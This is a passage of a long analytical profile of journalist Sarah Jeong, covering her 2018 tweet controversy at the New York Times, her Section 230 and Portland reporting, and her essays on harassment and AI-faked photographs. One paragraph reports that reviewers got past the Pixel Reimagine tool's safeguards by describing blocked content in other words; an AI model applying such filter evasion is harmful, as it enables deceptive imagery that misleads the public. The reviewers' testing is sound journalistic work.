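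This is good evidence that the goblin tweet was satire, and it shows how much the screenshot left out. It fits the Times's explanation less well, because Jeong was mocking a prominent writer's argument rather than imitating someone who had harassed her. It also doesn't explain the tweet about old white men. HuffPost read the tweets more broadly, as making fun of the fact that nothing Jeong said could threaten white people's power. That is plausible for #CancelWhitePeople, but a reader who saw only the tweet would have had to guess that this was what she meant.

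Jeong sounded less apologetic in April 2019, while she was on the board. She told Willamette Week, "I'm not embarrassed by any of those tweets," and said there had been "a context to all of it". This is consistent with her 2018 statement only if she regretted the language but still stood by the jokes.

### Dismissal and the case of Quinn Norton

Several people who disliked the tweets still thought Jeong should keep the job. In *The New York Times Shouldn't Fire Sarah Jeong for Racist Tweets*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, Soave (2018) argued that people should be able to apologise and carry on working without "armies of trolls" searching for the one remark that could end a career. He had also opposed Disney's firing of the film director James Gunn that summer over old jokes about paedophilia. He noted that technology writers are especially exposed to such searches because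 they spend so much time online.

Stephens similarly argued that Jeong's articles were better evidence of how she would do the job than her tweets. She had posted about 103,000 tweets in nine years, or 31 a day, and he compared Twitter to a drug that brings out the worst in people. He had spent several days reading her longer articles and found them "consistently smart and interesting". Jerry Coyne, the biologist who writes Why Evolution Is True, replied that plenty of people use social media without posting anything like her tweets. That weakens Stephens's excuse for the tweets, but not his argument about her articles.

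Even the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro opposed firing her, partly because the Times had known about the tweets when it hired her. But in The Daily Wire's *IRONY* he called her a hypocrite, saying she had cheered when online mobs went after other people.

The Times had a harder time explaining why it had treated Quinn Norton differently. Norton, a journalist who wrote about hackers, had been its previous choice for lead opinion writer on technology. The paper announced her appointment on February 13, 2018, and she lost the job within seven hours, according to TheWrap (2018). Twitter users had found posts in which she used anti-gay slurs, retweeted a racial slur and called Andrew Auernheimer, a hacker and neo-Nazi, "a terrible person & an old friend". Norton replied that she had used the slurs as a member of the LGBT community and had tried to talk Auernheimer out of his racism.

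The Times had looked at Jeong's tweets beforehand, so in August it was defending a decision it had already made. It had not reviewed Norton's, The Independent reported, and learned about them in February along with everyone else. Bennet said at the time that "this was new information to us". Norton's friendship with a neo-Nazi also raised a question that Jeong's tweets did not.

These differences help explain why the Times kept Jeong and dropped Norton, but they do less to justify it. Norton's defence, that outsiders had misread language meant for a particular group, closely resembled Jeong's, and the Times considered it for only a few hours. Soave suspected a political motive, since many on the left do not regard white people as a group that needs protection from insults. Coyne wanted the Times either to fire Jeong or to reinstate Norton. Quillette thought the paper should keep Jeong and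 admit that it had been wrong about Norton, which would at least have given it a consistent rule. Norton bore the Times no ill will but thought it had decided wrongly in her case. She hoped it had learned not to fire people over "social media fishing for out of context tweets".

### The comparison with Gamergate

The Verge's editors thought arguing over the tweets at all was a mistake. They said the people spreading them were using the tactics of Gamergate. In their account, trolls take a journalist's statements out of context and complain in the language of journalistic ethits until her employer disowns her, then move on to the next journalist. The Columbia Journalism Review (2018) made much the same comparison, describing Gamergate as a campaign that had turned the media's own norms of civility and balance against journalists.

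Jeong received racist abuse and death threats after the tweets spread. Snopes, a fact-checking site, found that by early August 4chan users were inventing racist quotations and attributing them to her. In October, a fake tweet in which she supposedly hoped that a white child had leukemia reached a wider audience, and Jeong had to deny writing it. Some 4chan users had questioned the quotation or rebuked the person who posted it.

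But the best-known tweets were genuine, and not everyone who objected to them was a troll. Roberts had said in a single tweet that Jeong was a great hire and that her posts looked racist. Some of her supporters called him a "moron" for it, while accounts that seemed to belong to white supremacists congratulated him. Some people can spread a quotation in bad faith while others are sincerely offended by it, so the Gamergate comparison is more useful for explaining how the controversy grew than for judging whether the tweets were acceptable.

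CJR attributed the different responses of the Times and The Verge largely to a generational divide. The Times tried to look impartial, so it conceded that the critics had a point. The Verge's staff had spent years dealing with online attacks and were more willing to judge their critics' motives, though CJR acknowledged that this might look hypocritical to outsiders. CJR also disclosed that Bennet sat on its board of overseers. Julia Carrie Wong, a Guardian reporter, pointed out that editors had encouraged young freelancers to build a following by being provocative on Twitter, usually while paying them about $150 an article, and that the same tweets could now lose them a job.

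The Verge criticised the Times more directly in February 2020, while discussing newer cases in which the Washington Post and ABC News had suspended reporters. Sottek, who had also written The Verge's 2018 statement, wrote in *To our fellow newsrooms* that the Times had "partially yielded" to the harassment by accusing Jeong of feeding the vitriol. HuffPost had also found the Times's wording patronising, but valued the paper's acknowledgement that an Asian woman had reason to be angry.

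Sottek is right that the Times blamed Jeong in part for the hostility around her, and "partially" is a fair qualification because the paper kept her. But Jeong had publicly expressed regret the same day, so the Times would have contradicted its new employee if it had defended the tweets outright.

### A year on the board

Most of what Jeong wrote as a board member cannot be distinguished from the board's other work, because editorials carry no byline even if one person drafts them. Soave had complained about this in advance, saying readers would find it hard to argue with Jeong's opinions if they could not tell which were hers. He considered this a reason to abolish unsigned editorials, not to dismiss her.

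Jeong gave her own views in a signed article on July 26, 2019, about Section 230 and the legal protection it gives platforms. Senator Ted Cruz had said that this protection depended on a platform being a "neutral public forum". Senator Josh Hawley had introduced a bill that would require large platforms to prove their political neutrality to federal regulators to keep it.

Jeong replied that the law contains no such condition. She pointed out that the section is under 1,000 words, so politicians had little excuse for misdescribing it. The law does not require a company to choose between being a "publisher" and a "platform", and it does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law. Techdirt's *NY Times Calls Out Politicians For Lying About Section 230* quotes her at length.

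She then compared Hawley's bill to the Fairness Doctrine, under which the government once required broadcasters to give balanced coverage of controversial issues. The Supreme Court upheld that rule in 1969 because broadcast frequencies were limited. Jeong argued that this reasoning fails online, where there is no limit to how much people can post, and that letting a regulator decide what counts as balanced was risky even in broadcasting. She acknowledged that Section 230 had prevented some people with real injuries from suing, and wanted Congress to debate that problem instead. This is close to her position in *The Internet of Garbage*, where she took harassment seriously but distrusted attempts to rewrite the law.

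Hawley answered that Jeong and the left had "sold out" to big technology companies, as Moran (2019) reported for Breitbart in *Josh Hawley*. Techdirt praised Jeong's article but thought it should have said that the senators kept making the claim because it pleased their supporters. Less than two weeks later, the Times's business section wrongly reported that Section 230 protected hate speech, and had to correct this to the First Amendment. Techdirt's *NY Times Publishes A Second, Blatantly Incorrect, Trashing Of Section 230* (2019) contrasted the error with the paper's earlier "editorial". That piece was Jeong's article, so even a board member's signed work could be mistaken for the view of the Times.

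In the Willamette Week interview, Jeong also described a trade-off in breaking up the largest technology companies. She said big companies are better at security and can apply a solution to everyone at once, but do more damage when they fail. She still suggested separating Instagram from Facebook, and YouTube and email from Google's search engine, because she thought more competition would change a lot. She was less interested in banning anonymity, since Gamergate's ringleaders were known by name. For sites such as 8chan, where users called for race war, she wanted the police to enforce existing laws.

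Jeong argued that any search ranking is a form of censorship, because hardly anyone reads the hundredth page of results. Her most unusual suggestion was therefore to think about free speech from the listener's side, and to push false claims about vaccines down the results when someone asks whether vaccines are safe. She credited the idea to the law professor James Grimmelmann and compared it to a spam filter, which also sorts by what the recipient wants to see. The comparison is weaker for someone who is looking for the false claims, and her interviewer asked whether this was just a friendlier form of censorship. Jeong answered that search engines already rank everything, so they cannot avoid making such choices.

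### Leaving the board

Jeong left the editorial board in August 2019, but her departure became public only on September 27, during an argument over cancelled subscriptions. Some readers had cancelled because the Times published details about the whistleblower who filed a complaint over President Trump's call with the president of Ukraine, and they feared for the whistleblower's safety. Jeong tweeted that the paper treats cancellations as a measure of real outrage, and that they "can back up dissenting views inside the paper". Mediaite's *NY Times Ed. Board Member, As #CancelNYT Trends* (2019) still described her as a board member.

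When CNN then asked the Times about her position, Kate Kingsbury, the deputy editorial page editor, replied that Jeong had decided to leave the board in August and would keep writing about technology as a contributor, according to the CNN report quoted in Hot Air's *Sarah Jeong no longer employed by NY Times editorial board* (2019). She had left before she posted the tweets about cancellations. Jeong told CNN that these were not a "call to unsubscribe". She said she was tired of people citing her work as a reason not to boycott the paper, and that good journalism elsewhere in the Times did not answer a reader's sincere objection to an editorial decision.

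Jeong said she wanted to "go back to reporting and writing long features" while staying involved with the opinion section on technology. She said the decision was hard because she would be leaving her colleagues. The Times called her a "contributor", and its spokesperson said she was now on contract and no longer an employee, though some accounts call her a Times columnist from this point.

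## Freelance work and the return to The Verge, 2019–2026

After leaving the Times's editorial board, Jeong freelanced for The Verge and other publications for a little over two years. She has also written for The Atlantic, The Washington Post and The New York Times Magazine, according to the PEN World Voices Festival.

On January 10, 2022, she rejoined The Verge's staff as deputy features editor. According to The Verge's announcement, the job consists of commissioning, editing and producing long articles, and she was hired during a drive to add 25 newsroom roles in 18 months. By November 2024 she was a features editor, and her author page at The Verge still listed that title in April 2026. Outsiders can rarely tell what an editor contributed to an article, and The Verge's *Features* list, which includes long 2022 pieces on airport security and on contractors who profit from disaster aid,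 names only the writers.

Jeong kept writing her own features. Two from 2022 concern the Department of Homeland Security, which enforces the border and protects federal buildings. *Chad Wolf, the illegal secretary* is about the department's acting head under President Trump. The other is about what some of its officers did in Portland, where Jeong lived.

### The Portland vans

On October 19, 2022, The Verge published *The Portland van abductions*, which Jeong wrote with Sergio Olmos, another Portland journalist. In the summer of 2020, Portlanders had been protesting almost every night outside the county jail after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd. Early on July 15, men in camouflage pulled two of the protesters into unmarked vans. Jeong and Olmos interviewed both protesters.

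The first was Evelyn Bassi, a cook who had lost her job and her home that spring. A bystander's video shows two men leading her to a grey Dodge Grand Caravan while she repeats that she has done nothing wrong. They drove her around for five or ten minutes while she sat on the floor, and asked about a laser pointer she did not own. Then one of them took off her helmet, and another said, "That's not him." They were looking for someone blond, and Bassi is a brunette, so they let her go.

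Later that night, other protesters were warning Mark Pettibone, a Trader Joe's worker, about the vans when one drove up. He ran, and the men caught him around the corner. They took him to a garage, photographed him with his belongings, shackled him and put him in a cell. He refused to answer questions without a lawyer. After what felt like an hour, they released him.

Two years later, Jeong and Olmos could not establish who had taken either Pettibone or Bassi, and they found no public record of the detentions. Customs and Border Protection had said that its agents moved a suspect to a safer place because a violent mob was approaching, but this does not fit Pettibone's account at all and only loosely fits Bassi's. An inspector general's report named several agencies that had taken part in the Portland operation, which cost over $12 million, but did not identify who had used the vans.

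Jeong and Olmos also examine why so many federal officers were in Portland. In late June, Trump had signed an order on protecting monuments that mentioned several cities but not Portland. Five days later, a Homeland Security memo on carrying out the order listed Portland as its first example, because protesters there had pulled down statues of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. Neither statue was a federal monument, and both stood more than four miles from the federal buildings downtown, but posts about them had spread widely on conservative Twitter. Jeong and Olmos infer that someone in the government was already looking for a reason to go after the city.

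The order of a list is weak evidence for that. They also give a duller explanation. The jail stands between two federal buildings, so people protesting against the local police often ended up on federal property. Manfield (2022), in *Why Did Those Minivan-Driving Feds Snatch People From Downtown Portland?*, thought the article weighed several theories and perhaps showed that no sense could be made of it. But more evidence for a political motive appeared a week later, when Levinson (2022), in *Newly un-redacted report shows how feds politicized response to 2020 Portland protests*, described an internal Homeland Security report on how Wolf and his deputy had tried to politicise intelligence work in the city. That report covers intelligence on protesters, though, and does not explain the vans.

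Jeong and Olmos are more convincing on how the vans affected the protests. By early July the crowd had dwindled to fewer than a hundred. After the video of Bassi spread, thousands of people came, many of them older and less radical than the regulars. Suburban mothers came dressed in yellow, and some fathers used leaf blowers to blow the tear gas back. When the federal officers began to withdraw at the end of the month, the cause lost much of its wider appeal. Jeong and Olmos conclude that withdrawing controlled the crowds more effectively than anything else the officers had tried.

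Pettibone's experience also connects the article to Jeong's earlier writing on harassment. After Oregon Public Broadcasting published his name, strangers called his employer, his parents and his brother, and sent him unhinged messages. He began to have trouble sleeping. He went back to the protests twice more and then stopped, although he was also worn out after about 50 days of them.

In 2025 someone noticed a matching Dodge Grand Caravan on a government auction site and raised the money online to buy it for mutual aid. By then masked immigration agents were detaining people from unmarked cars in several American cities, and The Verge's *A "snatch van" from the Portland van abductions* called the parallels between the 2022 article and 2025 "uncanny".

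### Saying goodbye to Twitter

Jeong wrote about her own harassment in *Goodbye to All That Harassment*, which The Verge published in December 2023, five years after the dispute over her tweets. The essay was part of a package on the death of the old Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought the year before and since renamed X. Lanark (2023) shared the package on the discussion site MetaFilter in *I've had a really good time on here*, which included a one-line summary of Jeong's argument that the things that made Twitter a powerful tool of social change also "made it suck".

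In her essay *Goodbye to All That Harassment*, Jeong connects the site's technical features both to harassment and to the site's role in the Arab Spring, #MeToo and Black Lives Matter, according to the Online Journalism Awards. The essay was a finalist for one of the awards in 2024.

Reposting illustrates how this could be true. On Twitter, anyone could show a stranger's words to people who had never heard of the stranger, and those people could pass them on. In 2018 a screenshot of Jeong's tweets spread this way from an obscure account to an actor with more than a million followers. A bystander's video of a police killing spreads in the same way. Hashtags also let strangers find one another, whether to describe abuse at work or to join in attacking somebody.

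Jeong uses her own case as evidence, describing panic attacks, bomb threats and being regularly cast as a villain on Fox News. Her experience is good evidence of what a mass attack does to a person, but not of how often such attacks happen, since few users are ever discussed on a television network. She also discusses how Twitter launched many journalists' careers while distorting the news business.

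The argument also complicates her earlier hopes for better design. In her book, she had proposed a pop-up for people who keep sending unanswered tweets. It might discourage a harasser, but it would also hinder someone pressing a police department for an answer. If the same features serve harassers and activists, a platform that makes harassment harder may have to give up some of what activists valued.

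She returned to the subject in a talk at XOXO's final festival in 2024. She said in a note for The Verge that the talk was mostly about "the harassment campaign that upended my life".

### Photographs as evidence

In August 2024 Google began selling the Pixel 9, a phone with an editing tool called Reimagine. A user could, in Google's words, "simply type what you want to see", and the tool would add it to a photograph. Google's example was wildflowers in a field.

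Jeong's colleagues used Google's Reimagine tool to make more disturbing pictures. Allison Johnson's *Google's AI 'Reimagine' tool helped us add wrecks, disasters, and corpses* called the safeguards "far too weak". Johnson later explained in WBUR's *Does a picture prove anything anymore?* (2025) that the tool resisted obvious words such as "crash" and "fire", but the reviewers found other ways to describe what they wanted. Google replied that some of the pictures broke its rules, and Johnson answered that anyone else could break them too.

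Jeong's essay about the tool came out on August 22, and beSpacific's *No one's ready for this* reproduces parts of it under the original title. She describes three fake images: an explosion from the side of a brick building, a crashed bicycle in an intersection and a cockroach in a box of takeaway food. Each took less than ten seconds to make, according to the passage in NextDraft's *Picturing the Near Future*. The images had no odd blurs or sixth fingers.

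Her argument depends on what people assume about a picture by default. Everyone reading the essay had grown up treating photographs as true unless there was some reason for doubt. People knew a picture might be staged or altered, but altering one convincingly took skill and special tools, so fakes were rare enough to ignore most of the time. In a passage from Pixel Envy's *Our Changing Assumptions About Photography*, Jeong points out that the words "Tiananmen Square" or "Abu Ghraib" bring the same image to most people's minds. In another passage, which a reader posted in the forum thread *Photographs no longer have any truth value*, she calls photographs "the linchpin of social consensus". A photograph also often saved people the trouble of finding witnesses, which made it "a shortcut to reality", a phrase quoted in onfocus' *No one's ready for this* (2024).

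Reimagine let people make convincing fake photographs without skill. Jeong expects that once anyone with a new phone can do this, people will assume a photograph is fake until someone proves otherwise. She worries about people rejecting real photographs at least as much as about people believing fake ones, the focus of most warnings about AI images.

In Marketplace's *In the era of AI, photos aren't what they used to be* (2024), Jeong gave the example of a tenant who sends the landlord a picture of a leaking roof and is told that it is "fake news". The tenant now has to prove that the leak is real, and may be able to. She also mentioned videos of police killings, which had contradicted official accounts and set off large protests. Someone who would rather not think about such a video can now decide that AI made it. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron had already coined the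 term "liar's dividend" for the advantage of being able to dismiss real evidence as fake. Jeong extends the idea to small disputes, which she predicts will turn into arguments over whose witnesses are more believable.

Isaac Reynolds, who manages the Pixel camera at Google, objected, telling WBUR that people have always altered photographs. Some versions of Dorothea Lange's *Migrant Mother*, from the 1930s, are missing a thumb. He thought viewers should always have been sceptical, even of the picture at the top of a New York Times article.

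Jeong concedes in the essay that people have used photographs to deceive for as long as photography has existed. But she argues that making fakes easy to produce changes how many there are, and so how far anyone can trust a picture chosen at random. A landlord who dismisses the picture of the roof is being unreasonable if one photograph in a thousand is fake, but has a point if one in three is. Pixel Envy's blogger, who had written a history of manipulated photographs, agreed that there is a difference between manipulation having always been possible and its becoming increasingly simple.

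People who follow technology might still catch many of the fakes, but most people do not spend their time on tech forums, as Jeong's colleague Jess Weatherbed says (quoted in Daring Fireball's *The 'Reimagine' Feature on Google's New Pixel 9 Phones Makes It Trivial*, 2024).

This answers Reynolds's objection well enough, but it does not establish that people's assumptions are about to reverse. That is a prediction about behaviour, and Jeong supports it with examples instead of measurements. There is another example on the blog Pixel Envy. The blogger was sure that a popular picture of a rose growing through pavement had been made with software, and searched for it in an old website's image-editing contests, but it turned out to be an entry in a photography contest.

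Jeong's readers disagreed about what to do. One writer saw only shady uses for a tool that adds invented events to photographs, which suggests making it illegal. Werd I/O's *No one's ready for this* discusses that view and replies that a ban is no longer practical. Jeong's own advice to Marketplace was sensible but modest for a problem she considers so large. She said people should talk frankly about what photographs can still prove and not reflexively call every picture fake.

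Google's main remedy was to label pictures edited with certain kinds of AI by attaching metadata, which is information stored inside the image file. BGR reported that Google Photos would start displaying this information, but expected it to help mostly people who already knew about the problem. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies manipulated media, told WBUR that social media platforms strip metadata from uploaded pictures and that anyone can remove it with ordinary software. A picture without a label may therefore still have been edited with AI.

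The tools have since improved faster than the labels. In 2025 Google built generative AI into the Pixel 10's camera, which Johnson, in *The newest Pixels put generative AI right inside the camera*, treated as further weakening the idea of a photograph. The Pixel 10 also signs its pictures with Content Credentials, a record of how each one was made, which can help an honest photographer if the record survives being posted. Starling Lab (2026), a research centre for authenticating digital records, wrote in January that experts could detect older kinds of forgery, but that the output of current tools was becoming indistinguishable from the real thing and making a thousand fakes is now as easy as making one.

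### Seoul, a copyright award and the war with Iran

Jeong was in Seoul on December 3, 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, South Korea's first since 1979. Thousands of people gathered outside the National Assembly despite the soldiers there, according to the BBC's *Fear, fury and triumph*. The Columbia Journalism Review noted that some lawmakers reportedly climbed in through windows to vote against the decree. The crisis ended after about six hours.

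Jeong posted from the scene on Bluesky, a rival to X. "The army is here," she wrote, and described angry middle-aged men pushing around two soldiers who "looked legit scared". She also mentioned that she was "pretty drunk". tclark (2024), in *South Korea's President Yoon declares martial law*, copied the posts to MetaFilter that day. The posts are a small part of the coverage, and two soldiers are weak evidence about the army as a whole. But they are an eyewitness account from a named reporter, the sort of evidence Jeong had expected, in her August essay, that people would need more often.

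In 2025 she won the Intellectual Property prize at the annual IP3 Awards for her writing on copyright law, including *The Internet of Garbage*. The awards are given by Public Knowledge, a Washington group that campaigns for an open internet.

Jeong's articles from early 2026 are more often about governments and protest. *ICE is afraid of children protesting* describes anger in Portland after immigration officers used tear gas on a family-friendly demonstration, and *Best gas masks* considers what it means for a government to gas civilians. She still covered intellectual property in shorter posts, including one explaining that a US patent examiner had rejected a Nintendo patent on summoning characters to fight, but the rejection was not final and Nintendo could still respond.

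*How Iran out-shitposted the White House* (Jeong, 2026), published on April 11, combines her interests in false images and state power. "Shitposting" means posting crude or absurd jokes to provoke people, and "AI slop" is low-quality material made with AI. Early in the year, the Iranian government had cut off the internet during mass protests. When dissidents got photographs and videos out anyway, the government called the images "Zionist AI slop", though it conceded that its forces had killed thousands of protesters.

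After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, accurate pictures began to help the Iranian government. State media posted high-definition video of explosions and grieving parents. A missile strike on a school in Minab killed 175 people, and aerial footage of the children's graves became a symbol of the war. Meanwhile, the White House posted Call of Duty memes. By mid-March, however, Iran's most prominent propaganda was AI-generated videos of Lego soldiers standing among burning Lego aircraft, with references to Jeffrey Epstein and the dead schoolgirls.

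Jeong compares this with the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, where civilians filmed much of the most powerful footage on their phones. Iran kept its internet blackout in place, cutting off many of the witnesses who could have made the government's case. There were signs, however, that it might restore access for people willing to spread an anti-war message.

Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab gave a simpler explanation in Axios' *The first AI-era war is a "slopaganda" battle to control memes* (2026). He said propaganda competes for attention, and familiar images such as Lego figures reach people who would otherwise ignore news of the war. The White House chose a similar style with no blackout at home, which suggests Brooking is right about much of the appeal. Jeong's account better explains why a government with real atrocities to show turned to cartoons.

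Only part of what she predicted in 2024 has come true in the war. Iranian officials tried to discredit real pictures by calling them AI, but the photographs from Minab still persuaded people, and the Lego videos were effective even though no one mistook them for real footage.
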